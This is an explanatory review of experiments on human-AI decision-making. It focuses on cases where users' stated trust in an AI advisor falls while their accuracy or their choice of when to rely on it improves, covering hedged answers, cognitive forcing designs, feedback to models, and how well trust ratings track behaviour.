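# When stated trust in an AI system falls while users' accuracy and reliance improve

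## What do trust, reliance and performance mean here?

People now make many decisions with advice from an AI system. A loan officer reads a computed credit score, or someone with a strange mole photographs it for an app. The person usually makes the final decision, so the outcome depends on both the quality of the advice and how the person uses it. Psychologists and engineers studied the same problem in autopilots and factory controllers long before current AI systems, and much of their writing, then and since, concerns trust.

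In some experiments, researchers changed something about an AI system and participants reported trusting it less, yet they decided more accurately or used the system more. One would naturally expect trust and results to rise and fall together, so that improving a system, or showing people how it works, would lead them to trust it more, use it more and decide better. A dissociation occurs when a change moves stated trust in one direction and performance or reliance in the other. Whether a given result counts as a dissociation depends on what the researchers meant by trust, reliance and performance, and these meanings vary between studies.

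### Attitude and behaviour

Two definitions of trust dominate research on AI, according to *Trust Us*, which compares the two works most often cited for them. Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004) defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. An agent here is a person or machine that acts on someone's behalf. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, writing about organisations in 1995, defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, which is an intention. *Trust Us* joins the definitions in a simple model in which a person forms the intention by weighing the attitude against the risk she perceives.

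Lee and See treat trust as an attitude rather than a behaviour. They borrow a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions and intentions shape behaviour, with other influences along the way. Trust therefore "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance". An operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but have no time to switch it on, or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. If "trust" meant using the controller, nobody could separate the effect of trust from the effects of workload or of the operator's confidence in her own skill.

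Reliance is behaviour, such as accepting a system's output, switching to it or continuing to use the system. Researchers can record this behaviour directly, but they have to ask people about trust because it is an attitude, which can't be observed. Stated trust, also called self-reported trust, is how much a person says they trust a system, usually on a rating scale.

A person can rely heavily on a source she does not much trust. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), researchers interviewed students about where they take their questions. The students trusted human teaching assistants and instructors far more than AI to know the answer, but turned more readily to AI because asking it was socially easier. The study used interviews and think-aloud sessions, so it illustrates the difference between trust and reliance but does not measure how common this pattern is.

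Research papers have often blurred trust and reliance. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2022) gives two examples from explainable AI (XAI), the field that tries to make the workings of AI systems intelligible to people. Lai and Tan asked participants to spot deceptive hotel reviews and found that highlighted words and example reviews increased trust, which they defined as the percentage of cases in which participants followed the machine. Cheng and colleagues showed participants how an algorithm decided on university admissions and found that the type of explanation made no difference to trust, which they measured with a survey scale. Both results could easily be true of the same system, because Lai and Tan measured reliance while Cheng and colleagues measured stated trust.

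The word "vulnerable" may also limit which studies measure trust. *Humans, AI, and Context* (2023) argues that a survey scale in a laboratory study without incentives or risks measures confidence, not trust, because the participant has nothing to lose. On this strict reading, much of the experimental research on trust in AI is about confidence. The term "stated trust" is convenient partly because it leaves this question open. It covers whatever participants report when researchers ask them about trust, whatever the stakes.

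### Trustworthiness and calibration

How much people trust a system differs from how much it deserves their trust. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi et al., 2020) calls trust "an attitude of the trustor" and trustworthiness "a property of the trustee". It considers trust warranted when it responds to what the system can actually do. A polished interface, for example, may well make users trust a program's predictions more without making the predictions any better. If someone secretly made the predictions worse, the users' trust would stay the same, so that trust is unwarranted even if the program happens to be good.

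Calibrated trust is trust that matches how often the system is right, overall or case by case. Lee and See drew the overall version as a graph with the system's capability on the horizontal axis and the user's trust on the vertical axis. Calibrated trust lies on the diagonal, overtrust above it and distrust below.

Matching trust to accuracy case by case is more demanding than matching it overall, and more useful. Jacovi and Miller imagine a model that chooses between two answers and is right half the time, no better than chance. Its errors follow a pattern, so it does well on one group of cases and badly on another. If an explanation reveals that pattern, the user can tell when to follow the model, even though its accuracy has not changed. A user who trusted it exactly 50% on every case would be perfectly calibrated overall but would gain nothing from its advice.

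### The usual experiment

Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which people answer questions with advice from an AI system. The researchers record the answers and then give the participants a questionnaire.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) provides a current example. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, and stated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, usually a chatbot, spending up to five minutes on each, and updated their answers. Only some participants learned the correct answer after each discussion. The researchers had a first answer, a piece of advice and a final answer for every question discussed, and a separate measure of stated trust from an exit survey in which participants rated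 the advisor.

Other researchers don't ask participants for an answer before showing them the AI's. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and showed most of them an answer from a fictional AI search engine straight away. The researchers did not expect anyone to know the answers unaided, so they saw little point in asking for a first guess. Without one, they could not see whether anyone changed their mind. They could count how often a participant's answer matched the system's, but, as they note, the participant may have arrived at the same answer without it. The number of matches is therefore easier to interpret when comparing groups that saw different versions of the system than on its own. Most studies of well-chosen reliance now ask for a first answer. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*,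 found this design in 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed.

In these experiments, the agreement rate is the share of decisions in which the user's final answer matches the system's. The switch rate is the share of initial disagreements in which the user changed to the system's answer, so it requires the user to give a first answer. Performance means team accuracy, the share of final decisions made with the system's help that are correct. Some researchers, including Kim and colleagues, also time their participants, but performance here does not include speed.

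### One hundred questions

Suppose a user works through 100 questions, each with two possible answers, and sees an AI's answer to each one. The AI is right on 70. She accepts 66 of the 70 right answers and 24 of the 30 wrong ones. The designers then change how the system presents its answers, and she (or another user just like her) repeats the task. She still accepts 66 of the right answers, but only 12 of the wrong ones.

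| | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, user accepts | 66 | 66 |
| AI right, user rejects (under-reliance) | 4 | 4 |
| AI wrong, user accepts (over-reliance) | 24 | 12 |
| AI wrong, user rejects | 6 | 18 |
| Agreement rate | 90% | 78% |
| Team accuracy | 72% | 84% |

The user agrees with the AI whenever she accepts its answer, so agreement falls from 90 cases in 100 (66 right answers plus 24 wrong ones) to 78 (66 plus 12). There are only two options, so she is correct when she accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one. Her accuracy therefore rises from 72 in 100 (66 plus 6) to 84 (66 plus 18). The AI is right in 70 cases in 100 both before and after the change, so its trustworthiness stays the same.

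Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice. The user first did this on 24 of 30 occasions (80%) and later on 12 of 30 (40%). Under-reliance is rejecting correct advice, which she did on 4 of 70 occasions both times (just under 6%). Both errors have caused harm in practice, and Lee and See open their review with cases of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit.

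Appropriate reliance means accepting the system's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, as Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) use the term in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. In the example, the user relied appropriately on 72 questions and then on 84. These figures match her accuracy only because each question has two possible answers. With five, she could rightly reject the AI's answer and still pick another wrong one.

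Recording the user's own answer to each question before she sees the AI's would give more information. Suppose that, before the change, her first answers had matched the AI's on 60 questions and differed on 40, and she had then switched to the AI's answer on 30 of those 40. Her switch rate would be 75%. Her agreement rate would still be 90%, but two thirds of that agreement would have existed before she saw any advice. Raees and Papangelis criticize both agreement and accuracy as measures because neither shows whether a user judged the advice well or merely happened to agree with the AI. More formal measures of reliance are meant to address this problem.

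### What "reliance improved" can mean

The user followed the AI on 78 questions instead of 90, so her reliance got worse if improvement means more use. But all 12 of the answers she stopped accepting were wrong, and they made up half of the wrong answers she used to accept. Her reliance therefore improved a good deal if improvement means choosing better when to follow the AI.

The two meanings come apart because of what a wrong answer does to each count. Let *p* be the share of questions on which the AI is right, *a* the share of its right answers that the user accepts and *b* the share of its wrong answers that she accepts. Then

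agreement rate = *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*

team accuracy = *pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*)

Each additional AI answer a user accepts raises her agreement rate. It raises her accuracy by the same amount if the answer is right and lowers it by that amount if the answer is wrong, so using the AI more can help or hurt. If the user had accepted every answer, her agreement would have risen from 90% to 100% and her accuracy would have fallen from 72% to 70%. If she had accepted all 70 right answers and the same 24 wrong ones, her agreement would have risen to 94% and her accuracy to 76%. The agreement rate alone also doesn't determine accuracy. A user who agrees with this AI on 78 questions could be right on as many as 92, if she rejects only wrong answers, or on as few as 48, if she rejects only right ones.

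A claim of dissociation therefore has to specify which improvement it means, because "trust fell while reliance improved" could describe two different events. Suppose the user's stated trust fell from 5 to 4 on a seven-point scale after the change, and she also used the AI less, but her accuracy rose. Her attitude and behaviour moved in the same direction, so the dissociation is between trust and performance, which is not psychologically odd. If she had instead reported less trust but followed the AI more often, her attitude and behaviour would have moved in opposite directions, and we would have to look for another influence on her behaviour.

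### Two assumptions

Behind much of the interest in trust lie two assumptions which the experiments put to the test.

Lee and See held that people tend to use automation they trust and to reject automation they do not, but a trust questionnaire cannot replace observing what people do. Scharowski and colleagues warn that researchers who measure only trust may wrongly conclude that people will rely on a system, and those who measure only reliance may wrongly conclude that people trust it. Even a rating that predicted use very well would not show whether the answers users accepted were right. From a single trust score after 100 questions, we might infer that a user followed the AI about 90% of the time. She could have accepted 70 right answers and 20 wrong ones and got the other 10 questions right, for an accuracy of 80%, or accepted 60 right answers and 30 wrong ones and got the other 10 wrong,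 for an accuracy of 60%.

The other assumption is that more trust is better. Jacovi and Miller report that researchers in explainable AI often present higher user trust as a main reason for building explanations. They amend this claim to say that explanations should raise trust in trustworthy systems and distrust in untrustworthy ones. Lee and See had already included "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust" among their recommendations in 2004. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) write in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* that "higher trust is not inherently desirable" and observe that much evaluation in the field still tests whether explanations increase trust.

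The example shows roughly how much the second assumption matters. Before the change, the user made 28 mistakes. Four came from rejecting right answers, and more trust might have prevented those. The other 24 came from accepting wrong answers, and to avoid those she needed to trust the AI less, at least on the questions it got wrong. If the AI were right on 99 questions out of 100, there would be only one wrong answer to catch, and a user who kept overruling it would do better to trust it more.

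## In which experiments did stated trust fall while results improved?

Kim and colleagues found that when a medical search engine hedged its answers, people were less willing to trust it and followed it less often, yet they got more questions right. This result is much like the worked example of one hundred questions, in which a user accepts fewer of an AI's wrong answers and just as many of its right ones. Other researchers have found parts of this pattern, but they did not all define a better result the same way. Some counted correct decisions, some counted continued use, and one team varied the AI's accuracy.

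### Hedged medical answers

Kim and colleagues chose eight questions, four that Microsoft's Copilot in Bing had answered correctly and four that it had answered incorrectly, and used its real answers, collected in July 2023. One group of participants saw the answers unchanged. A second group saw the same answers, but on half of the questions a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me" replaced the opening "Yes" or "No". For a third group, the hedge was impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems like"). A fourth group had no AI. Everyone could search the internet. The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedge did not indicate whether the answer was right.

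| | Plain answers | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intention to trust (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |
| Trust beliefs (1–5) | 3.90 | 3.86 | 4.00 | – |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
| Agreement rate | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Accuracy, all questions | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Accuracy where the AI was right | 88.5% | 90.2% | 88.7% | 77.9% |
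| Accuracy where the AI was wrong | 33.0% | 47.8% | 40.1% | 64.7% |

Compared with plain answers, first-person hedges lowered users' intention to trust the AI, their confidence in its answers and their agreement with those answers, and raised their accuracy. All four differences are statistically significant, meaning chance alone would produce a gap that large less than one time in 20. Impersonal hedges moved agreement and accuracy in the same directions, but by less, and none of their differences from plain answers is significant.

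Participants who saw first-person hedges scored lower than everyone else on one of the two trust scales, the intention scale, which measures whether people want to use the engine. They scored about the same on the belief scale, which measures whether people think the engine is able, well-meaning and honest.

Accuracy rose because participants dropped mainly wrong answers, as the last two rows of the table show. Since the AI was right half the time, dropping right and wrong answers equally often would have gained them nothing. They could not have identified the wrong answers from the hedges, so more checking is a likelier cause. Within the first-person group, people said they had searched the internet on 34.1% of the questions with a hedged answer and 23.0% of the others. They also did better than the plain group on wrong answers that carried no hedge (43.6% against 33.0%), so a few hedges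 may have made them warier of the whole engine. Kim and colleagues did not test that last comparison, and they call the whole split between right and wrong answers exploratory because they had not planned it before collecting the data.

The people without an AI scored highest, at 74.2%, compared with 72.8% for those who saw hedged answers. Hedging therefore prevented most of the loss in accuracy from using a poor AI. It is unknown whether the remaining gap is real, because the researchers did not compare those two groups. Nearly all the people without an AI (92.9%) searched the internet, and they took less time per question than the people who saw plain answers (1.57 minutes against 2.13).

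Hedging would help users less if the AI were right more often. In the first-person group, users' accuracy was about 3 points lower on hedged than on unhedged answers when the AI was right, and 8.4 points higher when it was wrong. If *p* is the share of questions the AI gets right, hedging an answer changes accuracy by roughly −3*p* + 8.4(1 − *p*) points, which is positive only while *p* is below about 0.7. For impersonal hedges, the loss was 11.7 points and the gain 15.2, so the break-even point is about 0.57. These estimates are noisy and leave out any general wariness that the hedges produced. Still, they suggest that an AI that is right nine times in ten and hedges at random would lower its users' accuracy, while one that hedged mostly when it was wrong could do much better.

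Reliance improved here only in that people chose better when to use the AI. They used it less, as you would expect from their lower intention to trust it, but their performance improved.

### Hedging in other forms

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) borrowed much of this design. Its 192 participants answered eight hard medical questions with help from gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, which was again right on four. The study used numbers and colours instead of the hedging phrase. One group saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer. Another saw a diagram that split the answer into a main claim and supporting or opposing arguments, each with its own score. A third saw the answer with individual words shaded red according to the model's uncertainty when generating them.

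Shading the words made people agree with the AI more often, whereas Kim and colleagues found that first-person phrases made people agree less often. The other two displays did not raise agreement, but they lowered people's confidence in their own answers. The diagram also led people to check outside sources less. None of the three displays reliably improved accuracy, and Villavicencio and colleagues think the difficulty of the questions may explain this. Another possibility is that a page of mostly unshaded words reassures readers. The effect of telling users that a model is unsure varies, so the result with phrases doesn't necessarily apply to scores and colours.

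Trust can also fall with little sign of a change in behaviour. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes an interface for asking a language model about scholarly papers, which splits the model's answers into claims and shows each claim alongside the evidence for it. Twenty-six people used both this interface and an ordinary one. They reported less trust in the model when they could see the evidence, a medium-sized drop (p = 0.015, where p is the probability of a difference at least this large arising by chance alone). Neither their reliance (p = 0.313) nor their confidence changed significantly. With so few people, the study could easily have missed a moderate change in reliance.

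Kim and colleagues recruited only people in the United States, who read the answers in English, and the results may differ in other languages. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports that people relied on confidently worded answers about 65% of the time on average, with high rates in every language tested. People relied on plainly worded answers less in German and French than in English. The medical experiment used a plain, unhedged answer as its baseline, so the same hedge might make less difference to a German reader who was already sceptical of plain answers.

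### A hedged forecast for gig drivers

In a field study, hedged wording was associated with more use of a system. For *Missing Pieces* (2024), Chen, Sadeh and colleagues built a scheduling tool for people who drive or deliver for platforms such as Uber and DoorDash. It used past jobs in the same city to estimate what a driver would earn in each hour of the week, then recommended the best hours within the driver's limits. Fifty-one drivers in four American cities signed up to use it for seven working days.

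Each driver saw one of four versions. The baseline gave a single estimate of the week's earnings, and the second gave an estimate for each day. The third gave ranges, with a pessimistic and an optimistic figure around the average. The fourth gave the same ranges but changed the wording from "it is estimated that you will earn" to "on average, based on historical data, a driver following this schedule will earn". This mild hedge mainly reminds the driver that the figure describes drivers in general.

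| Version | Daily trust (1–5) | Reliance (0–1) |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly estimate (baseline) | 3.16 | 0.324 |
| Daily estimates | 3.08 | 0.595 |
| Ranges | 3.52 | 0.503 |
| Ranges with hedged wording | 2.77 | 0.594 |

The hedged version had the lowest trust and nearly the highest reliance. These averages suggest the stranger kind of dissociation, in which people say they trust a system less but use it more. However, no pair of versions shows both a significant drop in trust and a significant rise in reliance. The hedged version differed significantly from the baseline in reliance (p = 0.041) but not in trust (p = 0.223), and from the version with plain ranges in trust (p = 0.018) but not in reliance (p = 0.486). Only the second comparison isolates the effect of the hedge, because the baseline also lacked ranges.

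The reliance score needs some care. Chen and colleagues gave a driver 1 for a day if she meant to use the tool at least as much on the next day and then filled in the next day's survey. She got 0 if she meant to cut back or pause, or if she failed to fill in the survey. Dropping out of the study therefore counted as not relying on the tool, and only 33 of the 51 drivers completed all seven days. The drivers also earned $2 for each daily survey and $20 for finishing, so the score partly measures who stayed in a paid study. (The figures in the table are model estimates for days on which the driver felt she had earned less than both she and the tool expected. On days when her earnings matched the tool's estimate, the model adds about 0.22 to reliance under every version.)

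Dropout may also have distorted the trust ratings. More drivers left the baseline and plain-range versions, and if the disappointed ones left, the remaining drivers' ratings would overstate trust in those versions. Chen and colleagues raise this possibility and partly answer it with ratings from the first day, when dropout was still fairly even and the baseline scored 3.67 against 3.22 for the hedged version. This gap appeared only after the drivers had worked a day with the tool. In a survey taken just after they first saw their schedules, the two versions scored almost the same, 3.34 and 3.37.

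Nobody measured whether the drivers made better decisions. The study can show more use, and whether more use meant better-paid hours remains open.

### Making people think first

Another way to reduce over-reliance is to make it harder to accept advice without thinking. Researchers call such designs cognitive forcing functions. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which applies the idea to AI-assisted writing, explains that they come from fields such as medicine and aviation, where a checklist or "diagnostic time-out" interrupts a snap judgement.

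*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021) reports the best-known test with AI advice. For each photograph of a meal, the 199 participants had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate from a list of about ten, then choose a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. The ordinary designs showed the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately, sometimes with its confidence level. Of the three forcing designs, one hid the suggestion until the participant clicked for it, another hid it until they gave a first answer, and the third made them wait 30 seconds.

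When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people followed it 64% of the time with the ordinary designs and 48% of the time with the forcing designs, a significant drop. On the complete decision, which also includes choosing the replacement, over-reliance fell from 30% to 26%, which was not a significant difference.

Overall accuracy did not improve. People picked the right ingredient 56% of the time with the ordinary designs and 57% with the forcing designs, and they got the complete decision right 35% and 33% of the time, respectively. On the quarter of questions where the AI was wrong, the share of people who picked the right ingredient rose from 8% to 27%, which alone would have raised overall accuracy on ingredients by nearly 5 points. Because it rose by only 1 point, people must have done somewhat worse when the AI was right, and the published averages imply a fall from about 72% to 67%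 on those questions. The forcing designs seem to have reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance.

As in the medical experiment, people without AI advice did better than both advised groups on the questions the AI got wrong, picking the right ingredient 49% of the time. But this AI was right often enough that, across all questions, both advised groups did much better than people working alone, who picked the right ingredient 42% of the time.

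Participants rated the statement "I trust this AI's suggestions for optimal replacement" at 3.91 out of 5 with the ordinary designs and 3.72 with the forcing designs. They rated their wish to use the system frequently at 3.78 and 3.62, respectively. Neither difference was significant, but participants found the forcing designs significantly more complex.

Buçinca and colleagues nevertheless conclude that there is a trade-off between trust and performance. Their evidence is largely correlational. When the AI was wrong, people who trusted and liked the system more did worse. This is weaker evidence than a change in trust caused by a design, because some people are more trusting than others and will accept more wrong advice whatever the design. The correlation could therefore appear even if no design had changed anyone's trust.

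The split is clearer when participants are divided by need for cognition, the psychological term for how much a person enjoys mental effort. In the half who enjoy it more, the forcing designs significantly lowered both trust, from 3.89 to 3.56, and the wish to use the system, from 3.75 to 3.44. Over-reliance in picking the ingredient fell from 77% to 57%. This group therefore reported less trust while relying on the AI more appropriately, at least when it was wrong, but their overall accuracy did not change. In the other half, trust was 3.93 with both kinds of design, and over-reliance fell from 50% to 37%, which is not significant in a group of that size.

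Somewhat surprisingly, the forcing designs put off the people who like thinking. They may have already been thinking and resented the delay, though they had also followed more of the wrong advice to begin with.

### Correcting a model's mistakes

In the experiments described so far, the researchers changed how a system presented its advice but not its accuracy. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) varied the accuracy in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*. They told 153 participants that an AI had found the human faces in a set of photographs, but the researchers had drawn the boxes around the faces by hand. Everyone reviewed three rounds of 30 images. Over the three rounds, the system's accuracy rose from 70% to 80% to 90% for some participants, stayed at 80% for others, and fell from 90% to 70% for the rest. Each participant saw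 18 mistakes in total.

Some participants corrected the mistakes by deleting boxes and drawing new ones. The researchers told them the system would learn from these corrections, and added a 45-second pause between rounds to make this believable. The others only marked each image as right or wrong, and believed their answers would go to the researchers afterwards.

In an experiment by Honeycutt and colleagues, participants who corrected a system trusted it less than the others did, whether it improved, stayed the same or got worse. The researchers had expected that correcting a system and then watching it improve would build trust. The effect was statistically significant (p < 0.01) but modest, accounting for about 5% of the variation in trust ratings. Participants who made corrections also underestimated the system's accuracy compared with the others. People who watched the system improve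 said that it had improved, but did not trust it more as a result. The researchers suspect that fixing a mistake makes it more memorable.

Honeycutt and colleagues measured trust once, at the end, and found it lower among participants who corrected the system than among those who did not. Both groups saw the same improvement, which the researchers had scripted, so it did not come from the corrections. The common summary, that trust fell while the model improved, is therefore a little misleading. Participants judged the system's output but made no decisions with its help, so the study did not measure whether lower trust went with better choices or more use.

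The experiment also changed two things at once, because the people who corrected boxes both did more work and believed that the system was learning from them. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) separated the two. The first of its three experiments used the face detector again, with 107 people and accuracy fixed at 80%. Some people corrected boxes and others only marked images right or wrong, and half of each group believed that the system was learning.

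Believing that the system was learning had no significant effect on any measure. People who corrected boxes were more likely to think that the system had got worse. The paper is inconsistent about trust. Its abstract reports that giving feedback lowered trust when the answers were objective, but the analysis of this experiment found no significant effect on trust from either factor. The experiment was not a fully independent repetition, because two of its four groups consisted of participants from the 2020 study.

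The other two experiments used text instead of faces. A simple program classified passages as coming from a history or a computer science textbook, and listed the five words that most influenced each decision. Some participants gave no feedback, some corrected the program's decisions, and some also listed the five words they considered most relevant. The choice of relevant words is partly a matter of opinion, even though each passage has a correct source.

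Giving feedback had no significant effect on trust in either text experiment, the first with 144 online workers and the second with 94 students. People in the face experiment thought the system became less accurate over the three rounds, while people in the text experiments thought it became more accurate. Its accuracy actually stayed constant in all three experiments.

Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that correcting an obvious mistake draws attention to failure, while choosing relevant words feels more like teaching the system one's own way of thinking. This is plausible and would fit earlier studies in which people liked systems they could adjust to their tastes, but the three experiments don't establish it. Text and photographs differ in many ways besides subjectivity, and the experiments didn't randomly assign participants to the face or text task. The 2026 face experiment also found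 no significant effect on trust, so the evidence for a contrast in trust comes mainly from the 2020 result.

### Six designs for advice on meals

A more recent experiment measured trust, accuracy and reliance together. Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, gave 108 people 20 questions each about choosing meals to manage diabetes. For every question, a participant answered alone, then answered again after seeing the AI's suggestion, and then a third time with the help of one of six designs:

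- a written explanation;
- a picture with the relevant parts highlighted;
- the AI's confidence level, beside an estimate of the participant's own performance;
- a request that participants enter their own confidence and guess the AI's;
- questions from the AI intended to prompt reflection;
- a chart comparing the participant's record so far with the AI's.

The AI was right on about 78% of the questions. In the second step, its suggestions strongly influenced participants even without a special design. When the AI was wrong, participants who had first answered correctly changed to a wrong answer in 94 of 203 cases (46%).

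Average trust was lower after the experiment than before it under all six designs, with drops ranging from 0.22 points for confidence levels to 0.78 for the chart. Only one drop was significant (p = 0.032), and the paper is inconsistent about which. It is the chart in the results table but the AI's questions in the text. Each design had only 18 participants, and with six separate tests there is about a one in four chance that at least one will look significant when nothing has changed. The fall in all six averages is more telling. But every participant had also just watched the AI make mistakes, and no group answered the trust questions twice without using one of the designs, so the drop may have come from using this AI at all.

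With confidence levels, participants' accuracy rose significantly (p = 0.004), and their reliance improved, as they followed more of the AI's right suggestions relative to its wrong ones. Trust fell from 5.22 to 5.00, but the drop was not statistically significant (p = 0.206). Some of the gain could have come from looking at the same question a third time, although every design allowed this and several brought no significant gain in accuracy. Decisions probably improved while trust stayed about the same.

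Chen and colleagues also found that individual participants who began with high trust tended to lower their ratings, while those who began with middling trust tended to raise them. They suggest that this may be a "calibration effect", in which experience brought people's trust closer to the level the AI warranted.

Regression to the mean would produce the same pattern. A person's rating depends partly on their settled opinion and partly on temporary influences, such as their mood or how they read the question. Many of the people who give the highest first ratings will have been pushed upwards by these influences, and the same push is unlikely to recur. Suppose ratings average 5 both times and the correlation between a person's first and second ratings is 0.5. The expected second rating is then 5 + 0.5 × (first rating − 5). People who first gave a 7 will on average give a 6, and people who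 first gave a 4 will on average give a 4.5, although nobody's opinion has changed.

The average first rating in this experiment was about 5.2, so a rating of 4 was below average and would tend to rise. To tell calibration from regression to the mean, the researchers would have needed either a group that gave ratings twice without using the AI in between or several ratings from each person beforehand. They would also have needed to check whether people's trust ended up closer to the AI's real accuracy, not just closer to the average rating.

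### Less trust, more use and better decisions

None of these experiments found that stated trust fell while both accuracy and the amount of use rose. In the medical experiment, trust was lower and accuracy was higher, but people used the system less. Drivers given hedged forecasts used their tool more, if use is defined generously, but nobody knows whether they made better decisions. In the meal experiment, confidence levels improved accuracy and helped people judge when to rely on the system, without a clear fall in trust. None of the later experiments repeated the first-person hedges with a newer model, so the strongest result still comes from only one sample of people and eight questions.

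The missing combination, in which stated trust falls while agreement and accuracy rise, is possible. Accepting more of an AI's right answers raises both agreement and accuracy, as the worked example showed, and users could do this while trusting the system less. But more use can help much only if users start out rejecting a good deal of right advice. These researchers mostly studied people who accepted too much wrong advice. Kim and colleagues used an engine that was wrong half the time, and people in the forcing experiment followed nearly two thirds of the AI's wrong ingredient choices. The easiest way to improve such users' decisions is to make them use the AI less. Researchers looking for all three changes would do better to start with a very accurate AI and people who often overrule it.

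The five lines of research also measured different things, which makes their results hard to add together.

| Study | Stated trust | Reliance | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, first-person hedges | Intention to trust fell; beliefs did not change | Less use, better chosen | Accuracy rose |
| Chen and colleagues, gig drivers, hedged version against baseline | Lower, not significantly | More use, with dropout counted as non-use | Decision accuracy not measured |
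| *To Trust or to Think*, forcing against ordinary designs | Lower, significantly only among people who enjoy mental effort | Less over-reliance on one of two measures | Better where the AI was wrong; no change overall |
| Honeycutt and colleagues, 2020, correcting a face detector | Lower than without corrections | Not measured | Only the system's own accuracy, which rose, held or fell |
| Honeycutt and colleagues, 2026, faces and text | No significant effect in any of three experiments | Not measured | Only the system's own accuracy, held constant |
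| Chen and colleagues, meal choices, confidence levels | Lower, not significantly | Better-chosen use | Accuracy rose |

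## How closely does stated trust follow what people do?

People who report more trust in an AI system usually follow it more often, but the link is weak. The two don't often move in opposite directions. More often, a new design changes what people do but not their trust ratings, or the reverse. How strong the link appears depends on whether researchers compare different people, track the same people from one decision to the next, or ask about AI in general.

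### Comparing one person with another

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, asked 298 people to imagine working in a university's student support office. Each person saw the records of 15 students, including grades, family background and tuition debt, and predicted whether each student would graduate or drop out. A simulated AI also made predictions and was right on 11 of the 15. About half of the participants made an initial prediction before seeing the AI's. Nobody learned the correct answers during the task, and everyone filled in a trust questionnaire at the end.

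Stated trust had a correlation (*r*) of .25 with the agreement rate. Correlations run from −1 to 1, and squaring *r* gives the share of the variation in one measure that goes with variation in the other, which here is about 6%. If both measures follow a bell curve, the participant who reported more trust would also be the one who agreed more with the AI in about 58% of randomly chosen pairs, compared with 50% if the measures were unrelated.

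Among the 146 people who had given first answers, the correlation between trust and the switch rate was also .25. Both estimates are imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of .14 to .35 for agreement and .09 to .39 for switching. The two behavioural measures correlated much more strongly with each other, at .70.

The correlation between stated trust and behavior is weak partly because of how they are measured. Noise shrinks correlations, and a switch rate is noisy because it uses only the few questions where a person first disagreed with the AI. The agreement rate also counts answers that people would have given without the AI.

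Differences between groups also suggest that trust and reliance respond to different things. People who felt they knew little about university studies reported less trust in the AI but relied on it as much as the others did. Asking people for a first answer had no overall effect on stated trust, but it multiplied their odds of accepting wrong advice by about 1.6. *To Trust or to Think* had found less over-reliance with a set of forcing designs that included this one. The newer result rests on only four wrong predictions, which were the same for everybody, so it may reflect those four students as much as the design.

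Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) found a closer link in *Show me the evidence*. Their 208 participants judged eight factual claims using an AI's verdict, its percentage certainty and two documents of evidence. For each claim, they chose whether to use the AI's prediction or do more research. The correlation between stated trust and choosing the AI's prediction was .425, which accounts for 18% of the variation. By the same calculation as before, about 64% of the time the more trusting of two random participants would also be the one who used the AI more.

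The correlation may be stronger partly because the questions and the behaviour were more alike. The trust questionnaire covered people's intentions as well as their beliefs, and the button they pressed was an explicit decision to use the AI or not. In the student support task, by contrast, a participant could agree with the AI's prediction by accident. However, choosing more research is not the same as rejecting the AI, because a careful person might want more research even while thinking the AI was probably right.

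Warren and colleagues also report the correlation between trust and use of the AI separately for their three groups, who saw different kinds of explanation. These correlations (−.35, −.17 and −.35) could fit with the overall figure of +.425 only if the groups differed greatly in average trust and average use. But the groups' use of the AI ranged only from 52% to 58%, and the kind of explanation had no effect on trust. The three figures average −.29, the same as the reported correlation between trust and use of the evidence, so they are probably correlations with use of the evidence that were mislabelled.

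People who trusted the AI more based more of their decisions on its explanations and fewer on the documents (*r* = .26). One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". Low trust may therefore change how people reach an answer without changing whether it matches the AI's, since a distrustful user who checks a correct verdict will often accept it.

In both experiments, people rated their trust after making all their decisions, so the influence could run in either direction. A person might follow the AI because she trusts it, or she might conclude that it is good after noticing that its answers kept agreeing with hers.

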